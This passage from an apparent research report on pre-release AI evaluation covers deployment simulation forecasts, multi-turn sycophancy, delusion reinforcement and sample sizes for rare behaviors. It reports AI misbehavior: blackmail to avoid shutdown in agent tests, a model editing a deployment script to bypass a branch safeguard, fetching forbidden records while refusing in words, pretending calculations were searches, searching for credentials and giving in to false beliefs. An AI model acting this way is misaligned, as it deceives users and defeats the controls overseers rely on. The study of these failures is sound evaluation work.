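In the first row, the simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. In the last three rows, it predicted that the rate would fall, but the rate rose. The error on emotional reliance is especially concerning because that category and mental health are the two closest to the behavior that OpenAI failed to catch in April 2025. For mental health, the simulation predicted a fall from 3.5 to 3.1, but the rate rose to 5.2.

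To compare the methods over all categories, Williams and colleagues gave each forecast a loss:

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Here N is the number of real replies the grader checked, K is the number that showed the behavior, and p is the forecast rate. The loss is lowest when p equals the observed rate K/N. The simulation had a lower loss than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. A statistical test of whether the simulation was more accurate gave a p-value of 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to the simulation about two times in three.

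A few common behaviors dominate the average, because an error of a given factor adds more to it when the behavior is common. If the researchers had left out fabricated facts, the average would have favored the simulation, so the comparison doesn't clearly favor either method. The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Part of this difference comes from how the categories were grouped, since a no-change forecast is by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second.

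The history of the GPT-5.4 forecasts weakens the evidence further. The researchers publicly registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes, both of which had favored the simulation. One was in the estimates from the Challenging Prompts, and the other was a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

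| Stage | Simulation against Challenging Prompts | Simulation against no change |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | better in 7 of 9 categories, p = 0.13 | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 |
| After release, outcomes unseen | better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 | better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 |
| Corrected after outcomes seen | better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 |

The final advantage over the Challenging Prompts is just statistically significant by the conventional threshold (p < 0.05), but Williams and colleagues say it should not be called confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts that existed before the release, which a launch decision would have relied on, did not show a significant advantage. The researchers still deserve credit for disclosing enough to make these criticisms possible. Developers don't usually publish anything comparable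 about their other tests.

### Why forecasts miss

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently or because the test setup differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with an extra run, in which GPT-5.4 answered openings from its own real conversations in the test setup. The overall error is then a product of two factors:

forecast / actual rate = (forecast / extra run) × (extra run / actual rate)

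In the first factor, only the conversations differ while the model and setup stay the same, so it measures the effect of changed traffic. In the second, only the setup differs, and the conversations come from the same deployment. The two factors can partly cancel. If changed traffic halves the forecast and an unfaithful setup multiplies it by 1.6, the forecast is 0.8 times the actual rate and looks more accurate than it should.

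For GPT-5.4, the test setup caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the test software generated replies differently from ChatGPT's own software, and they have since fixed this. They also think they sampled conversations from too long a period and would have done better with the most recent ones.

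This is fairly good news for evaluators, because a developer can measure the error from the setup before a launch by simulating the model already in service and comparing the result with that model's real behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this check for GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior, and several errors on misaligned behavior were too large to be chance.

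OpenAI now also compares the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate. If the simulation halves both rates, their ratio is still correct. Using this comparison, OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% with GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and judged that the model still met its safety standard. Its statistical test would flag up to one in ten categories by chance even if their rates hadn't changed, so a single flagged increase of this size is more a reason to read the replies than a firm prediction.

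The comparison fails if the setup affects the two models differently. OpenAI suspected this for GPT-5.5, because removing personal details from conversations may have led the grader to wrongly flag facts as fabricated, perhaps more often for one model than the other. It is unknown whether the GPT-5.5 forecasts were accurate, because by July 2026 OpenAI had changed its pipeline too much to compare them fairly with the real rates. To learn from its forecasts, a developer has to keep the old pipeline running long enough to check them.

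Changes in how people use the model are harder to correct for. Evaluators can't learn from GPT-5.2 conversations how people will use a tool introduced with GPT-5.4. The four releases in the study were fairly similar products, so its results are weak evidence about a release that changes what people use the model for.

### The case of calculator hacking

Calculator hacking shows both what the method can find and how badly it can miss. Suppose a user asks for a 15% tip on a bill of $84. The model does the calculation in its web-browsing tool, gets $12.60, and acts as though it had looked something up. The answer is correct, but the user is misled about where it came from. According to OpenAI, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in the study.

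The other categories' definitions help explain why none covered it. "Lying about tools" means misstating a tool's output or inventing a result, but here the tool ran and the model reported its output accurately. The model had not misrepresented its progress, because the task was complete. Nor had it fabricated a fact, because the sum was right. The only false part was the pretense of a search. A grader that checks for known faults one at a time can find none of them in such a reply.

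Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found the behavior. They conclude that the audit would have revealed it before the release. The conversation openings came from GPT-5, which did not have the behavior, so ordinary requests were enough to bring it out in the new model. This is the best evidence that an unselected sample can expose a fault nobody has named, though the researchers describe it as limited. It is a single case, and an easy one, because the behavior was common and they already knew about it. Their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehavior, so that release did not provide a second test.

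Even after calculator hacking had its own category, the simulation failed to forecast its rate. The rate was 11.0 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted a fall to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but the rate roughly tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. An evaluator who trusted the forecast would have concluded that OpenAI had nearly eliminated the behavior.

The researchers blame the test setup for most of this error. That is plausible for a behavior that depends on how the model uses its browser, although they don't identify the exact fault. This suggests checking how well the simulation reproduces any tool-related behavior in the current model before relying on a forecast for it. In the July 2026 simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI saw no calculator hacking. The pipeline had improved by then, so this is better evidence than the forecast of 1.7, but only real traffic can confirm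 the result.

### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Only the developer has recent private conversations, but outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with the real rates in ChatGPT.

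Estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. For pairs of models compared on a single category, estimates from WildChat matched the real ordering 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. WildChat is therefore a weak basis for judging whether one release is better than the last, but it is often enough to tell whether a behavior occurs in one conversation in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand.

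*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five OpenAI models, found that WildChat brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one. An outside group could therefore have seen the behavior without private data if it had the same access to the model and its tools. However, estimates from WildChat had errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to work with tools than in the other categories. Calculator hacking is one of those six, so the good match for GPT-5.1 was not typical.

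This is unsurprising given what WildChat contains. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Outside evaluators also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's grader uses to judge misaligned behavior. Without that reasoning, the average error on these categories rose modestly, from 3.6 to 4.0 times. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it was about three times larger. That makes sense, since a confident answer looks the same whether or not the reasoning expressed doubt.

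Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This is evidence against rejecting all synthetic prompts. They may be good enough to rank models that differ a great deal, and both methods may be measuring general quality. A release evaluation is harder because it compares two neighboring versions on one behavior at a time. In those comparisons, even difficult prompts from real traffic often indicated the wrong direction of change.

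### From chats to agent tasks

Even a representative sample of chats mainly provides evidence about how a model behaves in chat. More and more people use models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps by running commands, editing files or sending messages. A model may behave well in one setting and badly in the other.

Anthropic encountered this with its Claude 4 models. In tests that placed them as agents in fictional dilemmas, they sometimes took drastic actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this behavior mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. That training was enough for models that people mostly used for chat, but it did not carry over to agent tasks. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to the training chats, misbehavior in the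 agent tests fell substantially, even though the tools were no help with the requests.

They concluded that rewards in training were not the main cause of the behavior, partly because misbehavior declined during RL. Claude 4 is therefore an example of training leaving a problem largely in place, rather than of RL creating a bad disposition. It shows that training can improve a model's behavior in chat, and its scores on chat-style tests, without doing much to fix its behavior in agent tasks.

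A test becomes less informative when the training prompts are too similar to the test prompts. In the same study, training Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios that closely resembled the agent tests cut misbehavior from 22% to 15%, or to about 3% when the example answers explained the model's values. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehavior in a separate, broader audit. Training on chats in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma achieved the same improvement with a small fraction of the data, and also helped in the broader audit. Chat data can thus improve agent behavior, but an evaluator has to test agents to find out whether it did.

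Other researchers have compared what models say with what they do. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models from different companies simulated tools in fields such as medicine and finance, and asked them for things like confidential patient records. In some runs, a model refused in its written answer but had already used a tool to fetch the forbidden data. This happened 219 times, across all six models, even when the system prompt told them to check that each action was authorized. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise reports that some prompts a model always refused in plain chat led to violations once it had tools.

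Some of the 219 cases may be less alarming than they sound. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the written answer after all tool use had ended, so a model could have opened the records, recognized the problem and then declined to pass them on. That is still a violation if opening the records was forbidden, but it isn't quite the same as refusing an action while carrying it out. A test that scored only the final answer would have recorded a refusal in both situations.

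Deployment simulation could close this gap if it worked for agents, but an agent's next step depends on files, websites and earlier results that may have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools. They gave it the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

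They tested the setup on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw each task's real continuation beside a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. The simulated records therefore look realistic to a model, which is necessary for a good forecast but doesn't guarantee one.

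A simulation of employees' coding work predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. When employees began using the model, OpenAI saw an increase of similar size. But part of the sample came from employees' work with an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the simulation drew on more information about the new traffic than a forecast normally would.

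For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most kinds of misbehavior declined, but Astra searched for login credentials more often. References to a possible test also appeared far more often in Astra's reasoning than in the reasoning from the original traffic, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

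Some of the 34 cases show Astra getting around restrictions in ordinary work. It had also done this in OpenAI's written test with warnings and access restrictions, though not in the tests with blocked actions and forbidden infrastructure. In one of the simulated tasks, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes to a live product from an unreviewed branch of the code. A safeguard allowed only the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception and tried to deploy the changes.

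## Choosing how long the test conversations run

Deployment simulation and most benchmarks score one new reply. Many people have much longer conversations with chatbots, and OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. A one-question test can miss such problems for three reasons. First, a small chance of misbehavior in each reply adds up over many replies. Second, the model's earlier replies become part of its input, so one bad answer can lead to another. Third, users, together with whatever the product has stored about them, may keep pushing the model in one direction. An evaluator can estimate the accumulated risk with arithmetic, but usually needs long conversations to detect the other two effects.

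### How small chances accumulate

If a model misbehaves with probability p in each assistant turn, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n turns is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each reply independently has a probability p = 0.5% of failing, a one-reply test shows a failure in about one conversation in 200. Over 50 assistant turns, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. The chance is higher because there are more replies, not because the model gets worse during the conversation.

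A short test is much more misleading if the risk of failure rises as the conversation gets longer. Suppose the risk is 0.5% in the first reply and grows by 0.1 percentage points with each further reply, reaching 5.4% in the fiftieth. The chance of at least one failure in 50 replies is then about 78%, but over the first five replies it is only 3.5%, compared with 2.5% for a model whose risk stays at 0.5%. In 200 test conversations of five replies each, an evaluator would expect seven failures from the first model and five from the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

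Failures can also cluster in certain conversations. If a tenth of conversations carry a 5% risk per reply and the rest carry none, the average is still 0.5%, but only about 9% of 50-reply conversations contain a failure. An evaluator can't convert a rate per reply into a rate per conversation without knowing how the failures are distributed. To see whether risk changes with length, an evaluator can calculate how often the model fails at each reply among conversations with no earlier failure. The running total of failed conversations can't show this, because it never goes down.

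### Sycophancy under repeated pressure

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) presented SYCON Bench, an early benchmark for longer exchanges. It has 500 prompts of five turns each and measures when a model first abandons its position and how often it changes sides.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the conversations to as many as 25 replies. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who held a mistaken belief, never conceded, and made a new argument every time. It could choose from 24 tactics, including appeals to emotion and to popular opinion. A second copy of Claude Sonnet 5 judged each reply, and the conversation ended when the tested model asserted the false belief as its own view. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained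 that the sensors detect metal and still disagreed with the user in its ninth reply, but it adopted the user's belief in its twelfth.

The table shows results for 100 questions that contained a false assumption. The last two columns include only conversations in which the model had not yet given in.

| Model | Gave in by reply 5 | By reply 10 | By reply 25 | Gave in during replies 6–10 | During replies 21–25 |
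|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 20 of 75 | 7 of 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 20 of 58 | 2 of 28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 26 of 50 | 2 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 42 of 49 | 0 of 3 |

These totals include between two and eight questions per model that it got wrong at the outset, before the user applied any pressure.

Five replies were too few. DeepSeek and Gemini looked equally sycophantic after five replies but were 17 percentage points apart after ten. In a companion test with 100 questions based on stereotypes, GPT-5.6 Terra never gave in within five replies but gave in within 25 in 20% of conversations. Ten replies were a reasonable compromise on the false-assumption questions, revealing between 69% and 96% of the failures that 25 replies did.

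The results are weaker evidence that length itself makes a model more compliant. Among conversations in which the model had not yet given in, the risk that it would do so mostly fell after the tenth reply. That doesn't mean the models became firmer, because the questions on which a model gives in easily drop out first, leaving those on which it is more resistant.

Tang and colleagues also examined the reasoning of four models when they gave in. The reasoning still contained the correct position in 50–89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie.

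Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, criticize SPINE's conversations as near-continuous cross-examination. Their own simulated users raise everyday problems, such as a complaint about a colleague who missed a deadline, in conversations where the model replies five times. Across eight models, the share of conversations with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. About 94% of the failures that the judge cited came after the first reply, so a test that stopped there would have missed them. A high share is expected, since it would be 80% if failures were equally likely in all five replies, and the researchers designed the scenarios to build up pressure.

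FIGS also scores whether a model acknowledges what users say about their feelings and circumstances. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first, its sycophancy rate fell from 27% to 3%, but its failure rate on this second measure rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, another case of overcorrection.

Multi-turn conversations can produce more sycophancy or less. In medical conversations, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found sycophancy in 6.99% of multi-turn responses and 2.53% of single-turn ones, and four of five models showed the same pattern. But *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found that multi-turn pressure reduced sycophancy in the models' reasoning on all but one dataset.

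*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Fanous and colleagues that models agree more often when users state their view in the first message than when they object to an answer afterwards. One possible explanation is that a model defends an answer it has already given. An evaluator should test both situations, because a suite with only later objections could miss a model that agrees immediately.

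### The effect of the model's earlier replies

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks either in one complete message or in pieces over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces, and models that took a wrong turn early tended not to recover. The study measured ability, such as whether the final code works, rather than disposition, so it doesn't show that behavior deteriorates in long conversations, though evaluators sometimes cite it as evidence of this. Whether the drop reflects a loss of ability is also disputed. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a gap between what users mean and what models understand.

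In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's own earlier replies affect its final answer. They took completed conversations in which users had revealed a task piece by piece, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller sample, they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The improvement was almost identical, so the shorter text was not the reason for it.

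The average effect is small, but the effect in some conversations is large. The researchers selected 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than with complete instructions, then replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. The researchers tried about six replacements per conversation, so some of the improvements may have occurred only because the answer was borderline and any rewording could have changed it.

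This experiment also measures ability, but an evaluator could use the same method for dispositions. If a model gives in to a user in its twelfth reply, the evaluator can replace its earlier concessions with neutral text and regenerate that reply several times. If the model now usually holds firm, its earlier replies probably contributed to the failure.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analyzed 390,447 messages from the real conversations of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking while using chatbots. They estimated how much each message endorsing a delusion raised the odds that later messages would do the same. A user's message strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's own messages had a weaker immediate effect on its later ones, but that effect took two and a half turns to halve. Because such messages came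 often, their effects accumulated, and the chatbot's influence on itself became the largest, raising the odds of another delusional message about threefold on average.

These are statistical associations, and Mehta and colleagues caution that an unmeasured factor could explain them. For example, a topic that lasts for twenty messages would make a chatbot's earlier replies look influential even if it was responding only to the topic. An experiment that removed the conversation history also gives some reason for caution. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) interviewed chatbots as if they were therapy patients and recorded how often they produced narratives of inner conflict. When the researchers cleared the conversation before each question, 96.4% of the pattern remained, although the history did affect how the narratives developed.

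### Persistent users, stored memory and drift

Models can also move away from their usual character during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They recorded each model's internal activity while it played up to 275 characters and while it acted as an ordinary assistant, and used the difference to measure how assistant-like a reply was. Simulated users then held conversations of up to 15 turns with the models, 100 on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual character in coding and writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

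The content of the latest user message predicted much of a reply's position on the scale (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction) but little of the change since the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Much of the drift may therefore come from what users say later in a conversation rather than from its length. If so, a short test could detect some of it by using messages that people normally send late, such as an emotional confession or a demand that the model describe its inner life. The drift matters for safety because models that had moved further from the assistant end in one reply were more likely to answer a harmful question in the next (moderate correlations of 0.39 to 0.52).

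Stored memory can bias a model before a conversation begins. Jain and colleagues had 38 people use a chatbot for their normal queries for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. Five models then answered requests for personal advice with and without this background. A memory profile, a summary of what a system has learned about a user, increased overly agreeable answers by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. For Llama 4 Scout, the full conversation history raised agreement by 25%, while the profile made no significant difference.

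An evaluator can test the effect of a memory profile without a long conversation by adding the profile to a single question and comparing the answers with and without it. Separating the effect of the user from the effect of length is harder. Jain and colleagues took a first step by giving models synthetic conversations unrelated to the participant. Agreement still rose by 15% in Llama 4 Scout and 9% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so not all of the increase came from knowing the user.

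The most direct evidence about length comes from Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*. They took 589 excerpts from the conversations of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm, and had current models write new replies. When they added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. After controlling for how often a behavior had already appeared in the conversation, they estimated that adding 100 messages increased delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and replies that encouraged a personal relationship by about 6, but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

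These users are not typical, and GPT-4o wrote most of the earlier replies, so the tested models were continuing conversations they might never have reached on their own. But the short and long versions have the same users and subjects, so comparing them gives better evidence about context than comparing unrelated short and long chats.

Longer context can also make a model safer. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five models none, the first 50 turns, or all 116 turns of the same delusional conversation. Human raters then judged their replies to a set of worrying messages. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to get worse with more context, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly. The study used only one conversation, with a researcher playing the user, so the result may not hold for other delusions. Still, it is a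 good reason not to apply the same correction for length to every model, since a short test can make a safe model look worse than it is and an unsafe one look better.

### Why reinforcement learning may not control long conversations

A thumbs-up or a grader's score usually applies to one reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agreeing with a user's flawed plan scores 0.3 points more than pointing out the flaw. The plan later fails, and the next five replies each score 0.1 points lower as a result. Agreement therefore lowers the conversation's total score by 0.2 points. RL that scores single replies still makes agreement more likely, because it compares only the scores of the possible replies at that point, not their effects on later scores.

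Training on short conversations creates a separate gap. If no training conversation runs beyond ten messages, training never directly corrects what the model does at message 100, so its behavior there depends on how well it generalizes from shorter conversations.

Generalization may work well for some traits. In SPINE, all four commercial models gave in less often on stereotypes than on false assumptions (20–62% against 65–97% within 25 replies). Tang and colleagues suggest that safety training penalizes models for endorsing stereotypes, while no comparable training teaches them to defend a fact against a persistent user. If this hypothesis is right, it would explain why prolonged pressure affects some behaviors more than others.

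The evidence that short-term rewards cause long-term problems is mostly indirect. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the sycophancy of the April 2025 update partly to too much focus on short-term feedback. Lu and colleagues conclude from the drift they observed that post-training ties a model only loosely to its assistant character. Neither source reports a controlled training experiment that compares rewards for single replies with rewards for whole conversations. Tang and colleagues tested versions of the small Olmo 3 model with different post-training, but the base version often repeated the same reply, which the judge counted as holding firm. The comparison therefore reveals little about what training changed.

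Rewarding whole conversations wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either. If the score measures how satisfied users are at the end, a model could raise it by flattering them throughout.

A single agent run can last hours or days. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused access to a long-running model after the model took unwanted actions in limited internal use that its pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that tests should match the length of runs in real use. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that training for this skill produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. Of these results, this one comes closest to testing whether longer training helps, but the post gives no figures, and remembering an instruction is partly an ability.

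### Scripts, simulated users or real openings

Williams and colleagues provide the main evidence against long simulated dialogues: simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. Their simulations started from real conversations, which already contained whatever history and pressure had built up by that point. Long context may therefore matter more than additional simulated turns. Experiments by Moore and colleagues, which also generated only one reply at a time, support this.

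Williams and colleagues give no figures for this finding, and they were forecasting average rates, to which very long conversations may contribute little. Suppose 2% of assistant turns come late in long conversations and have a misbehavior rate of 200 per 100,000, while the rest have a rate of 10 per 100,000. The overall rate is about 14 per 100,000. If a new model doubles the rate in those late turns, the overall rate rises only to about 18, and a forecast could miss that change and still look accurate.

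When a test starts with the opening of a real conversation, that opening contains the old model's replies. If the new model is more flattering, the opening doesn't show how 30 flattering replies would have changed the user or the model's later answers. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss how the user and model adapt to each other. This limitation matters much more for a shift that takes time to build than for one that is visible in the first reply.

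A simulated user can respond to the new model, but the simulated user's behavior strongly affects the result. DeepSeek gave in within five replies on 50% of questions when tested with Tang and colleagues' adaptive user, compared with 20% with the fixed scripts from SYCON Bench. When they limited the adaptive user to four strategies, the figure was 33%. Across models, emotional appeals weakened the model's position in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 22% for plain disagreement. But a higher failure rate doesn't make a test more realistic, since few real users argue for 25 messages without conceding anything.

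Evaluators can partly check this by changing the simulator. Pulipaka and colleagues found that sycophancy rates stayed stable across three simulated users, although stronger simulators exposed more failures to acknowledge users' feelings. The problem is greater when researchers measure the simulated user's own beliefs. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that delusion-related language increased during conversations between simulated users and three models, but real users might have reacted differently to the same replies.

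Long simulations also take a lot of computation because the model reprocesses the conversation for each reply. If every exchange is equally long, the model processes 1 + 2 + … + 25 = 325 exchanges in a 25-reply conversation, compared with 15 in a five-reply one. Generating only the last of the 25 replies from an existing opening requires processing 25 exchanges. Software can save some of this work by storing earlier calculations, but the simulated user and the grader also require computation. Tang and colleagues limited each of their question sets to 100 items for this reason.

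| Method | Cost | Realism | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted messages | Low | Low, since the user can't react to replies | Misses failures that depend on adaptive pressure |
| Simulated user | High | Moderate, but the user may be unnaturally persistent | The old and new models end up in different conversations |
| Real opening with one new reply | Moderate for long openings | High for the user's messages | Earlier replies come from another model, and recent data are private |

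Real openings are the best starting point for a release evaluation, provided that it includes enough long ones and reports their results separately. The old and new models should answer the same openings, both with and without the memory profile. Scripts are useful for quick comparisons between versions. The evaluator can spend the remaining budget on simulated conversations of at least ten replies that test for traits likely to build up, such as sycophancy and the reinforcement of delusions.

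Some of these conversations should also run through the finished product. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, point out that researchers almost always test models through the programming interface, while most people use an app or website. The app may add a system prompt and stored memories, so even a long test without them can miss what users experience.

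## Choosing how many answers to sample: rare behavior and large-scale use

The number of answers sampled in a test limits how rare a behavior the test can reveal. This matters for reinforcement learning because training can greatly increase the odds of a behavior and still leave it rare. In the idealized formula for RL given earlier, a reward gap of 0.3 points multiplies the odds by about 20 when the optimization pressure β is 10. A behavior that appeared in 1 reply per 100,000 before training would then appear in about 20 per 100,000, and a test of 1,000 prompts would probably not catch it either before or after training. Users would still encounter it, because they send language models billions of queries a day. For this reason, Dorman and Gillman expect in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) that events developers never observed in testing will become prominent in use.

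### The chance of seeing nothing

The formula for failures in long conversations also applies to a test of n independent turns. If a behavior occurs with probability p in each turn, the chance of seeing no case is:

P(no case) = (1 − p)^n

Williams and colleagues measured calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 at 35.2 cases per 100,000 turns. An evaluator who draws 1,000 prompts at random from the same traffic has about a 70% chance (0.999648^1,000) of seeing no cases, and needs about 8,500 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At that rate, a million turns of real use contain about 352 cases.

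A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. An evaluator therefore needs about 3/p prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior. If n prompts show no case, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. A model that shows no case in 1,000 prompts could therefore still have a rate as high as 300 per 100,000, more than eight times the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4.

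Developers report evaluations that found no failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions one in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no cases of one kind of misbehavior in 2,800 runs. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of that misbehavior at about 107 per 100,000 runs, but only for situations like those in the test.

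Testing more prompts is a better way to find rare behavior than collecting more answers to the same prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 triggers a behavior half the time and the rest never do, for an overall rate of 50 per 100,000. An evaluator who collects one answer to each of 10,000 prompts has less than a 1% chance of missing the behavior. An evaluator who collects 100 answers to each of 100 prompts gets the same number of answers but has a 90% chance of including no prompt that triggers it. Repeated sampling is still useful for studying a prompt that already looks dangerous.

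### Detecting a change between versions

A release evaluation usually has to show that a behavior has become more common, which takes far more data than seeing it once. Suppose the old model's rate is p₁ and the new model's is p₂. A standard formula for rare events gives the number of turns needed from each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real change. To tell 10 per 100,000 from 20 per 100,000, an evaluator needs about 7.85 × 0.0003 / 0.0001², or roughly 235,000 turns per model. The old model would then produce about 24 cases and the new one about 47.

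The table gives approximate numbers of turns for other starting rates. The last three columns are per model.

| Old model's rate per 100,000 | 95% chance of one case | Rate triples | Rate doubles | Rate rises by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 7,900 | 23,500 | 78,500 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 78,500 | 235,000 | 785,000 |
| 1 | 300,000 | 785,000 | 2.35 million | 7.85 million |

Williams and colleagues found that emotional reliance rose from 12.6 per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.2 to 32.1 in GPT-5.4. Detecting that increase takes about 92,000 turns per model. The mental health category rose from 3.5 to 5.2, and detecting that increase reliably would take about 2.4 million turns per model, more than the 1.3 million conversations in the entire study.

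Testing many behaviors at once requires more turns. With 20 categories and a 5% significance level for each, an evaluator should expect one false alarm even if nothing has changed. Dividing the 5% among the categories prevents this, but detecting the doubling then takes about 450,000 turns instead of 235,000.

If the developer already knows the old rate precisely from real traffic, about 100,000 turns from the new model are enough to detect the same doubling. But this comparison works only if the test setup reproduces real use, and the large errors in the GPT-5.4 forecasts came mostly from a setup that did not match real use. Running both models in the same setup takes more samples but is safer.

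### When the grader makes more errors than the model

These calculations assume that the grader labels every turn correctly. If the behavior has a true rate r, the grader recognizes a share s of real cases, and it wrongly flags a share f of harmless turns, the measured rate is:

measured rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

Suppose the true rate is 10 per 100,000 turns, and the grader catches 90% of real cases but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless turns. It then produces about 9 correct flags and 100 false ones per 100,000 turns, so only 8% of its flags are correct. If the true rate doubles, the measured rate rises only from 109 to 118 per 100,000. Detecting that difference takes about 2.2 million turns per model, over nine times as many as with a perfect grader.

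A larger sample can't correct for a grader whose error rate differs between the two models. If the new model's style raises false flags from 100 to 110 per 100,000 turns, the measured rate rises slightly more than it would if the behavior had doubled, and more data would only make this false result look more certain.

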